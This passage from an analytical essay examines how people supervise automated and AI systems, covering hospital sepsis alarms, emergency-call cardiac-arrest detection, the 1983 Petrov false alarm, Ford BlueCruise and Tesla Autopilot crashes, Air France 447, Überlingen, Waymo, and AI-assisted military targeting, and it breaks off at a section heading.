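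Other trials are less encouraging. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports on SCREEN, a trial led by Yaseen Arabi in Saudi Arabia. Its alarm used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. Wards in five hospitals began with hidden alerts and switched to visible ones at randomly assigned times. According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones. The reported 15% reduction in the risk of death appears only after adjusting for the time period and for differences between wards.

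Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran from 2019 to 2021, most patients with visible alerts came later, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% of the others. But the finding of benefit therefore depends on whether the statistical model captured the pandemic's effects on those hospitals. The adjusted results also showed signs of harm. More patients with visible alerts started dialysis or similar kidney treatment (4.5% against 3.6%), and slightly more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. Staff who could see an alert were about twice as likely to give intravenous fluids within 12 hours. The trial cannot show whether the extra treatment caused the extra harm, though a sepsis alarm that leads to more treatment will also expose more people to the side effects of that treatment.

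A smaller trial found no benefit. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed heart ward. Screens showed how risk was changing for patients in some beds, and staff decided how to respond. The display did not reduce a combined measure of deaths, cardiac arrests and other emergencies. However, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display and tended to move sicker patients into them, evidently because they thought it was useful. These moves weakened the trial.

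### Alarms without randomised control groups

The evidence on the sepsis alarm TREWS is observational. Its much-quoted reduction in deaths of nearly a fifth comes from a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the program flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the case is clearer or the ward is better staffed, and either could improve survival without the alarm. Suchi Saria, who led the work, also founded the company that sells the program.

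A Korean study has a similar weakness. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. Some patients in the second group may have had their arrest before anyone had time to reassess them, which would make responding to alerts look more effective than it was. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a randomised trial of such alerts in several Korean hospitals.

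Before-and-after studies tend to report large benefits. Unanticipated deaths fell by 26% on a Toronto ward after it began using CHARTWatch, according to University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes 11 American hospitals that sent alarms from the Epic Deterioration Index, a general risk score, straight to their rapid response teams, the critical care staff who come to the bedside. The teams saw 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and deaths in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Other improvements in those years could have contributed, and the researchers give part of the credit to staff training.

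*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated the same index at Stanford with a stronger method. It compared patients who scored just above the alarm threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. The alarm prompted a nurse and a physician to review the patient together. This reduced emergencies such as transfers to intensive care by about 10 percentage points but did not reduce deaths, according to The Hospitalist. The Stanford study treated fewer transfers as a success, whereas the CONCERN researchers saw more transfers as part of theirs. Either could be right, because early treatment can make intensive care unnecessary and an early transfer can save a life, so counting transfers is a poor substitute for counting deaths.

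### Between the alarm and the treatment

A true alarm saves a life only if staff did not already know about the problem, they act on the alarm, and the treatment works. Suppose that staff in the imaginary hospital are already treating the problem in 50 of the 80 true alarms. If they act on half of the other 30, and treatment saves one in five of those 15 patients, the hospital's 1,070 alarms save three lives. A more sensitive alarm would hardly change that figure if staff already knew about the additional patients it caught.

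Staff often learned nothing new from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Outside researchers reported in 2021 that it had raised alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 septic patients whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a follow-up study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and drugs, and the model uses the record of those orders. Mirugwe reports that the model scored 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture, on a measure where guessing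 scores 50%. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from signs that doctors already suspected it.

CONCERN also relies on what staff already suspect, but it passes nurses' suspicions on to doctors who may not share them yet. This may be why it did better than the display on the heart ward, although neither system required staff to respond. On a specialist ward with continuous heart monitoring, staff may already have known most of what the display showed. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the heart-ward trial was much smaller and moves between beds weakened it.

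Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital system trains this version on its own patients, whereas the first used the same fixed formula everywhere. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model had a pooled score of 0.65 in a 2026 review, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic replied that most of the studies in the review had tested its older models. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, a large improvement, but they found that it burdened staff with many alerts. These scores also don't show whether fewer patients die.

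Sending an alarm to the right person can save time. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days. In a Thai hospital where patients already received antibiotics within a median of 50 minutes, a machine-learning alert saved only four minutes.

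### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says and explain how to give chest compressions. According to the Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without compressions. Gasping often misleads dispatchers because it can sound like breathing.

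*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen. Across about 169,000 calls, the program recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. When the program suspected an arrest, the study randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the alerts did not speed up recognition.

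Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not acting on the alerts. Dispatchers had some reason to hesitate, since only 17.8% of the alerts were correct. In the group that saw alerts, they failed to recognise 22 arrests despite a warning on the screen. If dispatchers had acted on every alert the program generated, shown or hidden, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances at the highest priority, about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have been only a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent, which seems reasonable if the ambulances are available.

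But the dispatchers' reluctance was only part of the problem. The trial included only arrests that the program had detected, and dispatchers recognised about nine in ten of those without help. Even if they had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned for.

Dispatchers who saw alerts recognised 296 arrests but gave instructions for chest compressions in only 206 of those calls. Some callers could not reach the patient, and there may have been other good reasons for not giving instructions. But the 90 recognised arrests without instructions were about four times as many as the arrests dispatchers failed to recognise, and an alert to a possible cardiac arrest does not help once the dispatcher has recognised it. The Ottawa Hospital is now preparing a Canadian study of a similar tool that also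 explains its estimate. The study will measure how often dispatchers recognise an arrest, how often bystanders give compressions and how many patients survive.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Nuclear early warning works like a hospital alarm, but the stakes are far higher and the base rate of real attacks is close to zero. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars later track the missiles in flight. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Once officers have checked and passed on the warning, a leader who wants to launch before the missiles land may have only a few minutes to decide.

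Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when the computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were exceptionally bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and no missiles came. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

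Petrov explained afterwards that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing, but he still called his decision roughly a fifty-fifty guess. He kept a false warning from reaching his superiors as a real one. Nobody can know whether he prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

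A rough calculation shows why he was right to doubt it. Suppose an attack comes once in 50 years on average, and the system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in 20 is real. If a crisis makes an attack ten times as likely, the figure rises to about one in three, even though the system is no more reliable. People therefore have the most reason to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when they are also most likely to act on it.

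The number of missiles changes the estimate again. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would start with so few missiles, but 90% of false alarms would show so few. Even in the crisis, the chance that the alarm is real drops from one in three to about one in 170. All these numbers are invented, and a planner who expected a small strike against Soviet command centres would have chosen others. They show how much Petrov could add by knowing something about war that the satellite system did not take into account.

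American officers also faced false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. They could catch the error this way because the sensors did not depend on the part that had failed.

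### AI and human control of nuclear weapons

AI could make nuclear warning safer by comparing data from many sensors faster than people can, which would leave leaders more time to think. It could also learn to recognise known causes of false alarms, such as reflections from clouds. But no country has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train and test the program on simulated ones. Nobody can measure how a nuclear alarm performs in a real attack the way a hospital can count the septic patients its alarm misses.

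However, if a program merges satellite and radar data into a single probability, the officer may no longer see that the two conflict. A good record could also make the officer less likely to question an alarm. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new. After 20 years without a false alarm, an officer in his position would have more reason to trust the system and less practice in questioning it.

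It is also unclear how the harm from missing an attack compares with the harm from acting on a false alarm. A launch in response to a false alarm could kill millions of people and start the war that the system was built to deter, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A leader who dismisses a true alarm may lose land-based missiles and much of the chain of command. But a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate, so it can wait for confirmation. The case for acting on an alarm alone is strongest for a country that fears an attack would leave it unable to retaliate.

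Four nuclear powers have made political commitments on the use of AI in nuclear decisions, with no means of verification. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

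The two statements rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which is worth doing. They offer less protection against a repeat of 1983, when people were in control throughout and the danger was that they would believe a false alarm from the machine. The 2022 commitment also covers the information that leaders receive, but an officer who merely passes on a computer's warning may satisfy it. Neither statement requires a second, independent sensor to confirm an attack, or gives the person judging the alarm more time.

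## Supervising a machine: driving and flying

Partial driving automation may fail without warning, so the driver has to notice the danger unprompted. In the formula for net extra deaths, the driver is the later check.

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, made the classic argument about supervising automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, yet they leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in unusual conditions. As the machine improves, these cases become rarer and harder, and the operator gets less practice. Bainbridge also found it ironic to install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then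 ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

This argument shows that the remaining work is hard, but not that automation costs lives on balance.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare event, declines with time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial in steps for two hours and report the occasional jumps of twice the usual length. They missed more of them after the first half-hour.

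People also miss more hazards when hazards are rare. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites two experiments with very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second to spot hazards with 80% accuracy. When only 1% of the clips did, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. Stopped cars in motorway lanes are much rarer than the hazards in these experiments.

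A supervisor can also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is nearby, what the machine is doing and what will probably happen next. Drivers who steer by hand have to keep this knowledge up to date, but a supervising driver who looks up from a phone has to rebuild it before choosing between braking and swerving.

They may have very little time to do so. At 72 mph a car covers 32.2 metres a second, or about 97 metres in three seconds. Suppose a stationary car comes into view 160 metres ahead. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second.

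| Speed | Driver is watching the road | Driver looks up three seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| 72 mph | Stops with 38 metres to spare | Hits the car at about 64 mph |
| 45 mph | Stops with 101 metres to spare | Stops with 41 metres to spare |

A driver who has been looking elsewhere may need more than the 1.5 seconds to respond. In a simulator study that the NTSB describes, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none of them crashed.

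### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep their eyes on the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars' automated systems braked or steered away before impact.

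#### What the cars could detect

BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow the car at speeds above 65 mph for any vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. A separate emergency braking system could respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds, but only when the combined radar and camera signals reached the highest confidence level, five on a scale of zero to five.

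The car in Philadelphia recorded a stationary vehicle, with a confidence of zero, only 0.4 seconds before hitting it. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing about the crash.

Ford told the investigators that, at long range, sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stationary vehicles, and that braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. It said its way of balancing these risks was consistent with the rest of the industry, and that it did not expect the current generation of such braking systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

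Since stopped cars are rare on fast roads, a more sensitive system could brake for many bridges before it prevented a crash. Hospitals face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases when they set the threshold of a sepsis alarm. Ford's choice is therefore defensible as engineering, but it left drivers with a hazard they were unlikely to expect. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not say that above 65 mph the car would not slow down for stationary vehicles.

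#### San Antonio: a driver looking at the map

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The police found no signs that he was drunk. The road was straight and lit. He was driving at 75 mph and could have seen the stationary Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds before reaching it. A woman driving ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

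A camera on the steering column monitored where he was looking. It had prompted two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. The system rated him as attentive throughout the last five seconds, when he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

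It did so because a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted its five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away about 96% of the time and never trigger an alert. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives credit for systems that also add up repeated glances away and respond when a driver has looked away for 10 of the past 30 seconds. The NTSB estimates that this driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds.

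Whether another alert would have saved the Honda's driver is less clear. The Ford driver had already received two alerts and had soon gone back to looking at the screen. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times that at which Texas law presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane.

#### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and probably a phone

The Philadelphia driver was going 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit at 3:16 a.m. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08, and a test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. She hit a car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist with a disabled vehicle, and both men died.

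The monitoring system recorded her eyes as on the road throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph from its camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver look at a phone held in the same position, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen. The camera, mounted on the steering column, captured the driver's face but not what was between the driver and the road.

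If nothing was in the way, she could have seen the stopped car from at least 524 feet away, about the 160 metres in the table. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before she arrived, and it may have blocked her view for part of that distance. At 45 mph, she would have taken nearly eight seconds to cover the distance instead of five. Ford offered a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to switch it on, and its settings allowed up to 20 mph over the limit.

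#### What the automation contributed

Drunk and distracted drivers also kill people in ordinary cars. Crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023. The Philadelphia driver might therefore have crashed even without BlueCruise, perhaps earlier in her journey.

The NTSB nevertheless concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation. It inferred this from their behaviour, but other evidence supports it. Several studies of real driving found that people handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when partial automation is on. Declining vigilance is probably a weaker explanation, because the crashes happened in the 26th and 16th minutes after the drivers started their cars, before the half-hour at which Mackworth's volunteers got worse. Both drivers seem to have stopped watching because they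 chose to do something else.

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended several changes, which it has no power to require. It asked Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could switch it off, and to allow less speeding. It urged NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and crash recording in all new cars with partial automation, and the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for such systems.

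Some of these measures would have helped in only one of the crashes. Emergency braking was already on in both cars, and speed mattered far more in Philadelphia. Better monitoring would have addressed both drivers' distraction, though a drunk driver may respond poorly to any warning. For that reason, the NTSB also repeated an older request for technology that detects alcohol impairment and stops or limits the car.

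### How a jury divided the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

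In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company in July. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

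The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what Autopilot could do, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains.

The case for Tesla rests largely on the driver's use of the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which several business groups filed in support of the company, says that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the pedal. It adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for roadside objects would cause false alarms.

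These points are a strong answer to the claim that the car should have stopped itself, but a weaker one to the claim that Autopilot made McGee inattentive, because a driver who expects the car to deal with obstacles has more reason to reach for a phone. The BlueCruise crashes are also relevant to the proposed remedies, because Ford's cars had both a camera and a restriction to approved roads, and their drivers still stopped paying attention.

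The jury's 33% is a judgement about legal responsibility. It does not mean that Autopilot causes a third of such deaths or made this crash a third more likely. If McGee would have watched the road without Autopilot, both his carelessness and the system were necessary for the crash.

Sometimes a driver creates the danger by overriding the machine. A Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

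### Air France 447: the machine hands back control

Although the crew of Air France Flight 447 had more than four minutes to take over, compared with seconds for the Ford drivers, everyone on board died.

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the two pilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The aircraft was still flying normally, and holding it roughly level would have kept it safe. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

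France's air accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew of Air France Flight 447 never recognised the stall, although a warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who took the silence as a good sign would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

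This was the kind of failure Bainbridge had described. The automation flew the routine part of the journey and gave the pilots control when the instruments disagreed. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Extra time does little to help people who do not understand what is happening, and these pilots had to work that out while flying the aircraft.

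But a sudden handover need not end in disaster. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. The icing of the probes, the confusing warning and the gaps in training all contributed to the accident, so automation alone was not to blame.

### Überlingen: the crew that rejected good advice

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying many schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after one crew acted against a correct order from its collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The aircraft had been approaching each other at the same altitude, and both had TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

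A Swiss air traffic controller, who was working two stations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, told them again to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

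The crew under-relied on TCAS, but not simply out of stubbornness. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to the controller's instructions. The crew had also received the controller's instruction before TCAS gave the opposite one.

The controller's order might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would probably have passed well below it. The TCAS orders would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Overriding TCAS therefore made the Boeing's correct manoeuvre dangerous too.

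International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. This makes sense because the TCAS units on the two aircraft coordinate with each other, while a controller may not know what instructions they have issued and the crew has no time to find out. The same rule would be dangerous in a BlueCruise car, because the driver can see a stopped vehicle that the system may miss. Whether a person should follow a machine therefore depends on which has better information in the time available.

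### Would it be safer to remove the driver?

If people are bad at supervising machines, it may be safer not to ask them to. A fully self-driving car, for example, never has to hand control to someone who is looking at a phone.

The best evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By June 2025 the taxis had driven about 96 million miles, and the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 91%.

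Small errors in the estimates for human drivers could not explain differences this large. But the company produced the analysis and chose where the cars drove. Up to then, the cars had carried passengers mostly on mapped city streets, while both BlueCruise crashes happened on highways at over 70 mph.

The mileage is also too low to show much about deaths alone. There are about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drive. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 96 million miles without a death. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A count of deaths can also mislead, because a driverless car can be involved in a fatal crash that another driver caused.

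Driverless cars also make errors that a person might have caught. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person driving might have realised she was under the car. A software error can affect a whole fleet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses.

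Waymo compares its cars with people who drive for themselves, not with people who supervise a partly automated car. Nobody has comparable figures for partial automation. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. In 2017 the NTSB had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with such systems on. In 2026 the NTSB closed the request, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. Without complete counts of crashes and miles, nobody can calculate whether supervised cars crash more or less often than ordinary ones.

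There is therefore a good case for removing the driver where a car can handle the whole task, as Waymo's record on city streets suggests, but not where the car was designed to need a supervisor. With nobody at the wheel, the Ford in San Antonio would still have hit the Honda, and other cars using BlueCruise would have no attentive drivers to brake for the stopped vehicles the system misses.

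## Approving a machine's proposals: military targeting

A driver using BlueCruise can check the car by looking at the road, but an officer who approves an air strike usually cannot see the target directly and depends on images, records and summaries that other people and programs have put together. If these are wrong, the officer may weigh the proposal carefully and still approve an attack on civilians.

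### From data to strike

When an armed force plans to attack a building, the work usually goes through six steps:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and informants supply information about a site.
2. Analysts judge what the site is for and enter its location and function in a database.
3. Intelligence staff and lawyers decide whether it is a lawful military target, and specialists may estimate the danger to civilians nearby.
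4. Planners rank the targets and match each one with a weapon.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
6. A crew carries it out, and analysts assess the damage.

For a moving target, such as a vehicle, all this may take only minutes.

The main American program for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 that trained software to find people and vehicles in drone footage. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes planners clicking and dragging to plan a strike in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and work out the fuel and munitions a strike needs. It also takes in material from large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents.

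Each of these contributions is a narrow task, such as determining whether an image shows a truck or which site to hit first. But the ranking, the choice of weapon and the summary may all start from the same database entry, so if that entry is wrong, the proposal will still look consistent.

### Approving and verifying

An officer who approves a proposal decides, sometimes from the proposal alone, that the strike should go ahead, taking the description of the target as true. Verifying the proposal means checking whether that description is true, which requires evidence from outside the proposal that is recent enough to show any change.

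Suppose a barracks became a clinic five years ago, but a database still lists it as a barracks. Checking a second, independent database won't reveal the error if its photographs are eight years old. An analyst who expects a barracks may also misread a photograph from this morning, mistaking the ambulances for army vehicles.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites since the database was last updated. An officer who approves all 1,000 is right 99% of the time, and a second officer who reads the same entries would miss the same ten errors. An analyst who looked at current images and recognised eight of the ten sites as civilian would cut the errors to two.

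The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US forces have improved at this in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that know about the civilians in the area, and confirming that a target is lawful before anyone approves the strike.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is one every 86 seconds over 24 hours. Assuming twenty people reviewed them without a break, they would have had about 29 minutes for each target, or half that if two of them had to check each one.

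A reviewer with 29 minutes can read a file and perhaps look at a recent picture. A thorough check means comparing several years of images, searching public sources and asking other analysts. If that takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours of work, which would keep the same twenty people busy for more than four days without sleep.

This calculation understates the time available to check buildings, because a military that expects a war can check them in peacetime. According to Albergotti's sources, fixed sites in Iran would have come from a list that the US military had compiled over decades, and reviewers would have looked at them again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The pace also slowed after the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. If twenty people divided these among themselves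 and worked around the clock, each target would get about 84 minutes. Reviewers therefore have the least time for targets that software finds during the fighting and for old entries that nobody checked beforehand.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Some crews have had to approve a machine's proposal in about a minute. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the jet did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

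British military investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. They also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. But the crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

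Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the deaths partly to the number of opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen somewhere. Engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles may have saved many lives, but the units also shot down two friendly aircraft. A crew with a minute to decide can hardly gather new evidence, so it needs to have the evidence already. The battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the air traffic.

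### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender, an Israeli army program, in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A manual check of several hundred cases had found errors in about 10%. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

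If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male catches such an error only when the program has marked a woman, so a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone would pass the check.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

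Both sides describe people making the decision, so the dispute is mostly about how well those people checked Lavender's proposals. It can't be settled from the army's written rules, because officers under pressure may skip required checks, or from the accounts of Abraham's six witnesses, who may not have seen what other units did. Records of which evidence officers opened, and for how long, would help a great deal, but the army has not published any. There is also no count of the people who died because Lavender had misjudged them.

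### The school in Minab

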